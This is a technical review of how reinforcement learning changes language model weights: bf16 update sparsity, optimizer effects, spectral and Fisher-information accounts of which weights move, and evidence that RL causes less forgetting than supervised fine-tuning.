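| Eurus-2 7B | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ (PRIME) | 40 |

If a weight in Eurus-2 starts at 0.0200195 and moves by the learning rate in the same direction at each step, its bf16 value would change after 4 steps at the SFT stage's learning rate and after 123 steps at the PRIME stage's.

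Still, the learning rate can't be the whole explanation. One of the preference-trained models, mistral-orpo-beta, had a higher learning rate (8 × 10⁻⁶) than either of the Tülu SFT stages, but at least 68.5 per cent of its weights stayed the same, far more than in any of the SFT models. These runs also differed in length, data and starting model, any of which could affect the count. Piskorz and colleagues held more of these things fixed in their own distillation experiments, where the learning rate again had a much larger effect on sparsity than the source of the training data.

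Developers can't simply remove the difference by running RL at SFT's learning rates. In Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO experiments, training became unstable at learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Current RL methods therefore use low learning rates partly out of necessity, and these rates cause some of the sparsity.

### Replacing Adam with SGD

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a simpler optimizer than Adam. In its plain form,

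step = learning rate × gradient.

SGD lacks Adam's division, so a weight whose gradient is 1,000 times smaller moves 1,000 times less. Researchers have long considered SGD a poor choice for training large language models. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee and colleagues tested SGD in RL on two Qwen models and one Llama model, with a much higher learning rate than they used for AdamW.

SGD did about as well as AdamW in mathematics and science. With answers of up to about 8,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0 per cent over six tests after training with SGD and 69.5 per cent after AdamW. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 56.8 per cent with SGD and 58.2 per cent with AdamW. These gaps are small for such tests, some of which have only 30 questions. SGD had a clearer lead in programming, where the 1.7B model's average success rate on the first attempt was more than 8 percentage points higher than with AdamW.

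But the number of weights that changed was very different:

| Model and training task | Changed with AdamW | Changed with SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 8.70% | 0.01% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 8.91% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, programming | 7.99% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RLVE | 13.31% | 0.16% |

RLVE is a collection of automatically generated reasoning tasks that become harder as the model improves. The paper's main claim, that SGD changes fewer than 0.02 per cent of weights and over 1,000 times fewer than AdamW, holds only for the 8B model. For the 1.7B model, SGD still changes about 80 to 150 times fewer weights than AdamW.

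Adam seems to spread visible changes over so many weights by rescaling gradients, which gives weights with weak gradients steps of nearly the same size as the others. SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients as Adam does but doesn't rescale them, changed as few weights as plain SGD. RMSProp, which rescales gradients without averaging them, changed 13.5 per cent of the weights in the 8B model, even more than AdamW.

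The optimizer also affects the rank of the update. On the measure that Mukherjee and colleagues use, it fell from 88.5 with AdamW to 26.1 with SGD in the 8B model. Some of this fall was unavoidable because sparsity limits rank. If only 0.01 per cent of the roughly 16.8 million entries in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix change, the rank of the update can't exceed about 1,700, or 41 per cent of the maximum. The nearly full rank of the updates in the 2025 study may therefore be partly due to Adam as well as to RL.

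### What sparsity is still evidence of

The bf16 count measures the weight changes that can affect a model running in bf16. Such a model uses only its bf16 weights to produce answers, so changes that remain only in the 32-bit copy have no effect on its behaviour. In the 8B model trained with SGD, about 800,000 changed values out of 8 billion account for all the differences in its behaviour.

A sparse update limits the information needed to turn the starting model into the trained one. When Miahi and Belilovsky trained a 7-billion-parameter model across machines connected by the public internet, they sent only the bf16 values that had changed. The average transfer was 108 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes, and the receiving machines reconstructed the weights exactly.

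The number of weights that change does not show how much the model has learned. AdamW changed hundreds of times as many weights as SGD in the 8B model, with almost the same test scores, and 32-bit training gave the same performance with no sparsity. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for measurements that predict forgetting and found that sparsity did not do so reliably.

Sparsity could be more informative when comparing two runs with the same starting model, number format, optimizer, learning rate and number of steps. If one run changed far fewer weights, its gradients were probably weaker or less consistent in direction. The UniReason models are closer to being matched in this way than most published pairs, but they may still have differed in learning rate or training length.

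*SparseRL-Sync* reports that, by the tenth update of a run, roughly three-quarters of the weights that changed had already changed in an earlier update. This might be because those weights matter for the task, but rounding would also cause small weights to change repeatedly. To show that RL preferentially changes certain weights, one has to separate these two effects.

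## Where the updates land: pretrained structure and sensitive weights

Rounding partly explains why RL runs from the same starting model tend to change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues argue that the deeper cause is a structure left by pretraining, which steers RL away from the most influential entries of each weight matrix. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, instead base their account on how sensitive the model's output is to each weight. The two accounts partly conflict. Experiments with randomly chosen weights suggest that RL doesn't depend on any one set of weights.

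### Singular values and principal weights

Take this 2-by-2 weight matrix, W:

```
 0.82   0.24
 0.24   0.68
```

The matrix W leaves the input (0.8, 0.6) unchanged and turns the perpendicular input (0.6, −0.8) into (0.3, −0.4), which is half as long. The two stretching factors, 1 and 0.5, are the singular values of W, and together they make up its spectrum. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions like these, with perpendicular outputs.

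Keeping only the strongest direction gives the best rank-1 approximation of W:

```
 0.64   0.48
 0.48   0.36
```

The principal weights are the entries of W in the positions where this approximation is largest. If we count the top three as principal, they are 0.82 and the two small entries of 0.24. The 0.68 isn't principal, even though it is the second-largest entry in W.

Zhu and colleagues use principal weights as a proxy for the weights where a small change affects behaviour most. Earlier work had found that disturbing principal weights did serious damage to a model's reasoning. Measuring sensitivity directly would have taken too much computation for models that write long answers.

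### From a limit on KL to a limit on the weights

The theory has three parts, which Zhu and colleagues call gates. The first limits how far one step can move the policy. They treat an RL step as an attempt to match a target policy. The target is the current policy with the probability of each answer multiplied by exp(R/β) and rescaled, where R is the reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. It therefore favours high-reward answers that the model can already give. For a small enough step, they prove that KL(new policy || current policy) is at most about KL(target || current policy).

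For RL methods without a KL penalty, the proof relies on clipping to keep every token's probability within the set limits, which clipping doesn't guarantee. In a run without the penalty, Zhu and colleagues found that KL divergence from the starting model rose steadily throughout training.

The next step turns the limit on KL into a limit on the weights. For a small weight change Δ,

KL(new || current) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ,

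where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the output distribution is to each combination of weight changes. If the sensitivity is at least μ in every direction the step can take, then ΔᵀFΔ is at least μ‖Δ‖². So if the KL is at most K,

½ μ‖Δ‖² ≤ K, which gives ‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ).

With K = 0.0002, the change can be at most 0.01 when μ = 4 and at most 1 when μ = 0.0004.

The second gate concerns the structure of the matrix. Standard results in matrix theory show that no singular value can change by more than the size of the change to the matrix. The leading directions turn by an angle whose sine is at most about that size divided by the gap between neighbouring singular values. In the example, a change of size 0.01 leaves the larger singular value between 0.99 and 1.01 and turns the leading direction by at most about 1.1 degrees, because 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If the singular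 values were 1 and 0.99, the same change could turn that direction by any angle. Large weight matrices have thousands of singular values, many of them close together.

The third gate is bf16 rounding, which hides the smallest changes.

All these limits apply to one small step. A thousand steps in the same direction could move the weights a thousand times as far. The proofs also require μ to be above zero, and a model with billions of weights probably has many directions that hardly affect its output. If a step moves the weights along those directions, μ is close to zero and the limit on the weights is too loose to be useful. The results about singular values also hold for an SFT step of the same size.

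The paper's proofs limit the size of a step but don't show that RL avoids principal weights, even though its subtitle says that RLVR "provably learns off the principals". For that claim, the paper argues that a step with a fixed KL budget can go further in directions that have little effect on the output, and it supports this argument with experiments.

### Singular values after RL and SFT

Zhu and colleagues compared the spectra of several models before and after training, including the UniReason pair, whose SFT and RL versions perform similarly in mathematics. RL left the singular values almost unchanged and rotated the leading singular directions only slightly, while SFT changed both much more.

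*On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found the same order in a controlled comparison on Qwen3-8B. It also tested on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's probabilities for each token.

| Training | Weights unchanged in bf16 | Relative change in singular values |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.1% | about 10⁻³ |
| On-policy distillation | 51.6% | about 10⁻⁴ |
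| RLVR | 77.2% | about 10⁻⁵ |

A small random change to the weights would also leave the spectrum mostly unchanged, so these small spectral changes are weak evidence that RL protects the spectrum. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a million entries but only 1,000 singular values. If a small change points in a random direction, only about 1/√1,000 of its size, or 3 per cent, goes into the singular values. The rest rotates the singular vectors.

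*ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, made this comparison for a 1.5-billion-parameter model after more than 3,000 RL updates. The part of the change that altered singular values was about 2 per cent of the total for RL and 32 per cent for the SFT stage before it. On a scale where a random change of the same size scores 1, RL averaged between 1.02 and 1.35, depending on the type of matrix, and SFT between 89 and 1,364. RL therefore disturbed the spectrum about as much as a random change would. This counts heavily against the idea that RL avoids changing the spectrum, and suggests that SFT is the unusual case.

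A model's behaviour can also change while its singular values stay the same. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) has the same singular values as W, but it maps the input (1, 0) to (1, 0) instead of (0.82, 0.24). In *ISO*, Zhu and colleagues put the original singular values back into an RL-trained model, and the model kept most of its gains. Training only the singular values brought little improvement.

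They also studied a vision-language model trained with RL first for spatial reasoning and then for controlling a robot. When they tried to reconstruct the trained weights while keeping the original weights' leading input and output directions, a median of 87 per cent of the change remained unexplained, even with everything else free to vary. Keeping the original singular values and using the new directions left only 1.8 per cent unexplained, so almost all of what RL learned was in the directions.

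### The positions that change

The overlap between runs, which was well above chance in the five 1.5-billion-parameter models described earlier, is separate evidence. Zhu and colleagues also found that the changed weights form stripes. In the matrices that compute attention queries, keys and values, some whole rows change much more than others. In the matrix that combines the attention outputs, the same is true of columns. The stripes were visible after 240 steps and in the same places after 1,200. Rounding alone would produce this pattern only if small weights were concentrated in those rows and columns.

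RL also changed fewer principal weights than chance predicts, and more small weights. In the Qwen3-8B comparison, 73.5 per cent of the weights that RL visibly changed were in the low-magnitude group, compared with 31.9 per cent for SFT. Rounding could also produce this pattern, since principal weights tend to be large. When Zhu and colleagues left out the weights that are both principal and small, the overlap with principal weights fell further. But this left only the large principal weights, which are the hardest to change in bf16, so rounding could explain that drop too. A better test would compare principal and non-principal weights of the same size.

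Their most direct test changed the structure of the weight matrices without changing the model's output. In two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, they rotated the matrix that produces the attention values and canceled the effect with a matching rotation in the matrix that takes them as input. In one of the layers, they also shuffled the attention heads. They then ran RL and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from a run on the unmodified model. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in all the others.

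This shows that the choice of positions depends on how pretraining happened to arrange the individual weights. It doesn't show that the spectrum matters, because a rotation leaves the singular values alone. Rotating the example matrix W can give

```
 0.8   −0.3
 0.6    0.4
```

which still has singular values of 1 and 0.5. But the two smallest entries, which were in opposite corners, are now both in the right-hand column. If RL simply changed small weights most visibly, the overlap would collapse in the same way.

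### Training with some weights frozen

Zhu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different groups of weights frozen. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests:

| Weights trained | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal only | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal only | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
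| Small only | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights gave the worst result both times. Freezing weights that are both principal and large had almost no effect on performance after 500 steps. These results fit the theory, but the evidence for an advantage over a random choice is weak. Nearly all of the 1.5-point lead over a random 74 per cent of the weights came from AIME 2024, a test with 30 problems. On the other three tests, the random set scored the same on one, higher on one and slightly lower on one.

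The learning rate may also have limited how much the principal weights changed. At 10⁻⁶, large weights need many steps in one direction before their bf16 values change. The principal-only run moved away from the starting model most slowly, as it would if its steps were too small.

### Why insensitive weights get weak gradients

Zhang and colleagues use the Fisher information of single weights. Let h be the rate at which the log-probability of an answer changes as one weight changes. The weight's Fisher information is the average of h² over the model's own answers:

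F = E[h²].

The average of h itself is zero, because probabilities always add up to 1 and any increase for some answers means a decrease for others. The expected RL gradient for the weight is the average of the reward r times h. Subtracting the mean reward r̄ for the question makes no difference, since h averages to zero:

g = E[(r − r̄)h].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product can't exceed the product of the root mean squares. Therefore

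|g| ≤ √E[(r − r̄)²] × √E[h²] = (standard deviation of the reward) × √F.

In the earlier example with three right answers out of eight, the standard deviation was about 0.484. A weight with a Fisher information of 0.0001 would then have an expected gradient of at most 0.00484.

The same upper limit holds for SFT, except that the first factor measures how far the training examples are from what the model would write. If the model would give the example answer one time in a million, that factor is about 1,000. The limit therefore allows SFT to push hard on weights that RL barely pushes, but it doesn't prove that SFT does.

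Zhang and colleagues also explain why so many weights have low Fisher information. After "She drank a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are likely. A weight change that raises the scores of both words equally leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, average Fisher information per token was 16 per cent of what it would be if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely, and after 1,000 RL updates it was 4 per cent. Part of this may just reflect confidence, because a model that gives nearly all its probability to one token has low Fisher information whichever token it is.

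They then tested whether Fisher information, measured before training, can pick out the useful weights. The 1 per cent of weights with the highest values included 47.4 per cent of those with the largest gradients, compared with 1 per cent by chance. Next they trained only the selected weights and froze the rest. The starting model scored 22.65 per cent on MATH-500 and full training raised this to 56.41 per cent. The figures are averages over four training runs per set of weights:

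| Weights trained | Score, highest Fisher | Share of full gain | Score, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 49.65% | 79.98% | 23.21% |
| 0.1% | 51.41% | 85.21% | 23.90% |
| 1% | 55.03% | 95.90% | 31.07% |
| 5% | 56.01% | 98.82% | 47.59% |

This is much stronger evidence than the results for principal weights, because the differences are large and the selection uses nothing from the training run. But it covers only one small model and one task. The inequality also concerns gradients, which Adam rescales, so a weight with a small but steady gradient can still change a lot.

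This result is hard to reconcile with the first theory. Zhu and colleagues say that RL tends to move weights in directions that have little effect on the output, but here training a few of the most sensitive weights was enough for most of the learning. The two groups measured different things, which may explain part of the conflict. One counted bf16 changes, a count that includes many small weights that may have moved without helping, and the other measured test scores, which depend on what the changes do. Principal weights are probably also a poor proxy for sensitive ones. If the two were nearly the same, training only the principal weights should have worked well.

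### Random weights can work too

*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* is evidence that RL does not need the sensitive weights. It reports RLVR runs on small Qwen models that trained only a random 1 per cent of the weights, using 20 different random sets. Nearly all the sets matched or beat full training, though any two had only about 0.5 per cent of their combined weights in common. Random sets of 0.05 per cent did about as well, but performance collapsed at around 0.01 per cent.

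Zhang and colleagues got almost no improvement from training a random 0.1 per cent of weights, probably because their learning rate was too low. They used 5 × 10⁻⁷ for every set, while the experiments with 20 random sets used 10⁻⁶ for full training, 10⁻⁴ for 1 per cent of weights and 10⁻³ for 0.1 per cent. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, so training a random hundredth of the weights gives about a hundredth of the total effect per step. Raising the learning rate 100-fold makes up for this. Sensitive weights need no such increase because each one has a larger effect. However, training collapsed more often at the higher learning rates.

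The paper's explanation is that useful updates lie in a small number of directions, each spread over so many weights that almost any large enough subset can reproduce them. It estimates that about 44 directions matter, but the estimate comes from 150 saved gradients, so it could not have exceeded 150. Performance also broke down with only about 49,000 trainable weights, which is still far more than 44, so the number of directions doesn't explain how many trainable weights are needed.

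*Sparsity May Be All You Need* (Rios, Dognin and colleagues, 2025) applied random selection outside RL, to supervised classification. Training a random 0.05 per cent of Mistral 7B's parameters gave 97.3 per cent accuracy on film reviews, compared with 97.4 per cent for full training. The task left little room for differences, since training only the final classification layer gave 94.9 per cent.

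Other weights can also learn the task, but the sensitive weights learn it efficiently at an ordinary learning rate.

### The same positions but different directions

Two training runs can change the same weights in unrelated directions. For example, if one run changes four weights by (+1, +1, −1, −1) and another changes them by (+1, −1, +1, −1), the positions match, but the cosine similarity of the updates (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) is 0.

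Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of RL models, one pair with 1.5 billion parameters and the other with 7 billion. Within each pair, the cosine similarity between the two models' updates was near zero in almost every layer. In the 7-billion-parameter pair, one run changed 14.3 per cent of the weights and the other changed 23.3 per cent. In total, 11.5 per cent of the weights changed in both runs, compared with about 3.3 per cent expected by chance. Of these shared weights, 49 per cent moved in opposite directions, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

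That reconciles the two findings. The starting model strongly influences which stored values change, through weight size and perhaps sensitivity, but affects the direction of those changes much less. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest one reason in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*. With low-rank adapters and small learning rates, they found that the update direction changed faster in RL than in SFT. The difference appeared once training subtracted the group's mean reward, even with the same fixed set of answers. In their analysis, this subtraction removes much of the gradient that all the answers share, which would otherwise keep successive steps aligned.

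The lack of shared direction has exceptions. Wu and colleagues also compared DeepScaleR, a mathematics model, with DeepCoder, a programming model. Both had changed 18.5 per cent of the weights, and only about a tenth of those had moved in opposite directions. Overlapping teams trained the two models, so similar training settings may partly explain the agreement.

A cosine similarity near zero also doesn't rule out a small shared component that produces most of the effect of training. Ye and colleagues found that the strongest direction in an RL update can produce most of the gain in reasoning while making up little of the update's total size. If the updates from two runs shared only one direction, and it made up 5 per cent of each update's sum of squares, their cosine similarity would be 0.05.

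The differences between runs seem to matter when developers combine models. Wu and colleagues averaged the weights of the two 7-billion-parameter RL models, which had scored 72.5 and 80.1 per cent on MATH. The averaged model scored 63.0 per cent, below the 71.5 per cent of the model both had started from. Averaging two SFT models that had scored 71.5 and 45.5 per cent gave 71.9 per cent, slightly above the better of the two. Some of the RL drop may come from badly formatted answers. The scoring seems to be sensitive to format, since DeepCoder scored 57.3 per cent on MATH but only 4.8 per cent on the easier GSM8K.

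## Does reinforcement learning forget less than supervised fine-tuning?

RL can cause forgetting, as the "alignment tax" on InstructGPT showed in 2022. In 2025 several groups tested whether SFT causes more forgetting than RL for the same gain. In most direct comparisons it does, often by a wide margin. But models trained with RL have also forgotten a great deal when trained on several unfamiliar tasks in a row. Most of the tests also can't distinguish between an ability the model has lost and one it has just stopped showing.

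### Comparing methods at equal performance

To measure forgetting, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, summarize each training run with two numbers:

- gain = accuracy on the new task after training − accuracy before
- drop = average accuracy on the other tasks before training − accuracy after

A negative drop means that the other tasks improved.

A drop in scores on older tests means little without the gain on the new task, because a method that hardly changes the model will do it little damage. Suppose a model starts with 40 per cent on a new task and 70 per cent on a set of older tests. Gentle SFT raises the new-task score to 50 and lowers the older-test score to 69. Aggressive SFT takes the two scores to 65 and 55, and RL takes them to 65 and 68. Comparing RL with gentle SFT would suggest that RL forgets slightly more. But when RL is compared with aggressive SFT,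 which reaches the same score on the new task, RL loses 2 points on the older tests and SFT loses 15.

Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when they fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers. A learning rate ten times lower reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

Shenfeld and colleagues dealt with it by training dozens of models with each method, using different learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths. They then looked for each method's best trade-off, the highest score on older tests at each level of performance on the new task. The curve through these best runs is called a Pareto frontier. They fitted a smooth curve to the runs within two percentage points of it.

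Using a frontier avoids judging SFT on badly tuned runs. It may also make SFT look a little better than it would in practice, because finding the best run requires scores on the older tests, and a developer who looks only at the new task could easily choose a worse one.

### Learning one new task

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through post-training, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For RL they used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. For SFT in mathematics they sampled up to 16 worked solutions per question from DeepSeek R1 and kept a correct one, covering 96 per cent of the questions. GPT-4o supplied the chemistry answers.

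The older tests covered common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. As RL raised accuracy on the new task, scores on these tests barely changed. SFT could reach similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting. The contrast was sharpest in mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a steep drop on the older tests. In chemistry and tool use, SFT lowered these scores only slightly at first, but much more as the model approached its highest accuracy on the new task.

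They ran a similar comparison on OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot arm. They trained it to pick up a can and tested forgetting by having it open and close drawers. RL again had the better trade-off between learning the new task and keeping the old skill, so the effect isn't limited to models that write text.

Chen and colleagues used four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each one on instruction following, on general knowledge (MMLU), or on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For SFT, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the answers and the researchers removed the wrong ones. These are the results for the two larger models, in percentage points:

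| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

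Qwen on MMLU is the closest to a matched comparison, because SFT and RL gained about the same amount. SFT lost 14.6 points on other tasks, while RL lost almost nothing. On instruction following, SFT gained more than RL, so some of its larger drop may come from learning more. That explanation doesn't apply to Countdown, where RL gained more than twice as much as SFT and RL's scores on other tasks rose slightly.

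SFT also did badly on answers sampled from the starting model, which suggests that the damage did not come only from using a different model's answers. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU this way, the drop was 34.6 points, compared with 28.9 for SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.3 for RL.

Each drop is an average over five tests, two of which measure how safely the model responds to harmful requests and to attempts to bypass its safeguards. Safety is worth testing because fine-tuning often erodes it, but the average can hide a large loss on one test. Llama's drop of 3.4 points after RL on instruction following could be a slight decline on every test, or a fall of 17 points on one safety test and no change on the rest.

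### Learning several tasks in a row

When a developer keeps adding skills to the same model, each round of training can damage what earlier rounds taught. Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, studied this with Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes both images and text as input. They also found that RL caused less forgetting than SFT.

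Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, object that Lai and colleagues' tasks were too easy to retain. The datasets were two to seven years older than the model, so the model might have seen closely related material in pretraining. A similar objection could apply to Shenfeld and colleagues' older tests, several of which date from 2019 to 2021.

Luo and colleagues built a harder sequence of tasks from five datasets released between May and October 2025, covering medical images, finding the shortest route on a map, geometry, jigsaw-like puzzles and financial charts. They chose tasks on which the starting model scored badly and gave the correct answers low probability. Then they trained Qwen3-VL models of three sizes on the five tasks in order, using SFT, GRPO or GSPO (a variant of GRPO).

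The route task shows how much a model can forget during RL. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 20.8 to 85.9 per cent after training on routes with GSPO, then fell to 59.6 per cent after training on geometry and 39.9 per cent after training on puzzles. With GRPO, the score rose from 20.8 to 46.1 per cent but finished at 15.3 per cent, below its starting score.

These falls in score may overstate the underlying change, because an answer counts only if every step of the route is right. If a model gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes a ten-step route 82 per cent of the time. At 92 per cent per step, it completes only 43 per cent. A modest loss of accuracy at each step can therefore halve the score, though the score is still what matters to someone who needs a working route.

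Luo and colleagues also tested abilities the models had before this training, using 11 scores that cover mathematics, documents, charts, counting and general questions about images. The table gives the average fall in percentage points. For the five new tasks, the fall is measured from the score just after training on each task to the score at the end of the sequence.

| Model size | New tasks: SFT | New tasks: GRPO | New tasks: GSPO | Earlier abilities: SFT | Earlier abilities: GRPO | Earlier abilities: GSPO |
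|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 22.2 | 11.6 | 14.8 | 15.1 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| 4B | 22.5 | 10.9 | 14.1 | 14.6 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| 8B | 20.0 | 9.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 4.7 | 6.0 |

The average fall on the new tasks understates forgetting for every method, because it includes the fifth task, which was trained last and so could not be damaged by later training. Without that task, the 4B model's average fall is 13.6 points with GRPO and 28.1 points with SFT.

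These results show that RL can cause forgetting, but they are consistent with the claim that it causes less than SFT, which had the larger average fall in every comparison in the table. On some individual tests, though, scores fell further after RL. The 8B model's score for reading documents, for example, fell from 68.2 to 43.3 per cent after GRPO, but only to 66.1 per cent after SFT.

The comparison with SFT is also uneven. Luo and colleagues trained the SFT models to answer directly, without reasoning, to avoid using solutions written by people or other models. The RL models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Some of the damage from SFT may therefore come from teaching the model to skip steps it needs for other tasks.

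Unfamiliarity is a plausible reason that RL forgot so much. In a simulation with simple probability curves in place of language models, Chen and colleagues also found that their stand-in for RL began to forget once the new task was far enough from what the model already did. But Luo and colleagues changed several things at once, using a newer model and different tasks from Lai and colleagues. A low probability for the correct answer can mean that the task is new to the model, or just that it is hard or has an odd answer format. Choosing tasks with low starting scores also left more room for scores to rise during training and then drop. A skill that goes from 21 to 86 per cent can fall a long way before the model is worse than when it started.

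The studies also differ in what was forgotten. Shenfeld and Chen mainly tested abilities the models had before the experiment, while most of the forgetting that Luo and colleagues emphasize is of skills learned a few hundred training steps earlier. Recently learned skills may be easier to lose. Luo and colleagues' tests of earlier abilities are closer to the definition of forgetting used so far, and in those tests the losses from RL averaged 4 to 9 points, which is smaller but not negligible.

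Luo and colleagues prevented most of the forgetting by penalizing further changes to the weights that had moved furthest during earlier tasks. When they added 2.5 per cent of each matrix's weights to the protected set after each task, the 4B model's drop on the new tasks shrank from 14.1 to 2.4 points, and it learned the tasks about as well as before. Protecting a random set of the same size made almost no difference. So the model could retain all five skills, and ordinary RL had overwritten some of them unnecessarily.

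### Changes that accuracy tests miss

Most of these experiments measure whether answers are correct. A model can keep its accuracy and still become worse to use, for example by refusing reasonable requests or losing track of what a user said earlier. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) combines 28 existing benchmarks to measure such changes. It groups the benchmarks by whether they test what a model can do when prompted well, what it tends to do by default, or how reliably it carries out instructions, such as producing a valid file format or citing the right source.

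One study trained seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data, using either SFT or DPO. Its reported changes are relative to the starting model, so a fall from 60 to 54 per cent is a change of −10 per cent. In a check with matched training conditions, the average change was −2.7 per cent for DPO and −12.7 per cent for SFT.

A standard knowledge test would not detect some of the largest changes. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data improved slightly on general knowledge and instruction following, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4 per cent. After SFT, the Gemma models' answers were 39 per cent shorter on average. Even DPO cut performance in other languages by about 9 per cent in some models, and made the Llama models 7.1 per cent less likely to refuse unsafe requests.

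Little of this is direct evidence about RL, because DPO doesn't train on responses that the current model samples. Thede and colleagues did run GRPO on three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using about 41,000 legal examples and a legal reward model. They call the experiment preliminary. The average change was about −4 per cent, close to DPO's. But the Llama model lost more of its ability to follow instructions and keep to a required format, a loss that a test of legal or general knowledge would probably have missed.

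They also trained each model for a fixed amount instead of comparing methods at equal gains in legal or medical skill. A method that forgets little may therefore also have learned less. In their experiments, two common ways of limiting forgetting, averaging the trained weights with the original ones and training with LoRA, reduced it only when the model also ended up with less of the new skill.

Not every change is a loss, either. Shorter answers could suit a lawyer who doesn't want an explanation, even if they annoy someone who does. One of the most severe results, a 55 per cent fall for Gemma, comes from prompts from which Thede and colleagues had deleted the final question. The test counts a refusal to answer as a failure, but a model may be right not to guess at the missing question.

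### Lost abilities and hidden ones

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Countdown puzzles using either SFT or RL, and tested it against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday requests. The model won 41.6 per cent of comparisons before training, 0.0 per cent after SFT and 42.0 per cent after RL.

The model had probably begun to treat every request as a number puzzle, since two passes through 10,000 puzzles are unlikely to have erased everything it knew about answering questions. A user would find the model useless either way, but the distinction is crucial for the thin-layer claim, which predicts that abilities survive training even when they no longer show in its answers.

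An ordinary benchmark score can't separate the two cases, because it measures how a model responds to one style of prompt. A low score shows that the model didn't produce the right answer to that style of prompt, but another might have worked, and comparisons of SFT with RL rarely test this. A stable score is more informative, because a model that still solves the problems has kept whatever it needs to solve them.

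Several findings suggest that some of the abilities these tests record as forgotten are only hidden. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a well-chosen prompt or a little retraining brought back abilities that had seemed lost. In Thede and colleagues' experiments, Llama's instruction-following score was 13.5 per cent below its starting level after SFT, but only 1.7 per cent below it after a further round of DPO. They also found that many models whose default behaviour had changed a lot still showed their earlier abilities when prompted suitably.

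Luo and colleagues' detailed results contain another example, in which the 4B model went through successive rounds of SFT. Its score on medical images fell from 69.1 to 43.0 per cent when it trained on puzzles, then rose to 52.1 per cent when it trained on financial charts, with no further medical training. Financial charts can't have taught it much medicine, so at least some of the nine-point gain probably reflects knowledge that the model still had but that habits learned from the puzzles had kept it from using.

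Other evidence points to real damage. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* describes an experiment on the image encoder of a Qwen2-VL model, the part that turns images into a form the language model can use. Researchers trained the whole model on spatial reasoning with either SFT or GRPO, then took out the encoder and retrained it. The SFT model's encoder still did worse than the original, while the GRPO model's did about as well. More retraining might have closed the gap, but a change in answering style alone couldn't explain it.

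Shenfeld and colleagues suspected that mismatched answer formats might explain some of the lower scores, so they also examined the language models' internal representations. They fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to the starting and trained models and compared which paragraphs each model represented as similar. On a scale where 1 means that paragraphs have the same neighbours in both models, RL scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56, for models with similar accuracy on the new task. SFT had therefore changed the representations much more. This makes it more likely that the lower scores reflect real loss, but doesn't prove it, because a reorganized network can still contain the same information.

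The stable scores after RL in the single-task experiments are fairly good evidence that the tested abilities survived. The low scores after SFT are weaker evidence that abilities disappeared. Neither result shows what happened to untested abilities and tendencies.

### Where the finding holds

The evidence that RL causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning is strongest for models of up to about 8 billion parameters that have already been trained to follow instructions and are learning one new task with answers a program can check. Two groups found much less forgetting with RL in this setting, using different models, tasks and ways of comparing the methods. Both attribute the difference to training on answers the model currently generates, and Shenfeld and colleagues link forgetting to how far the model's output distribution moves.

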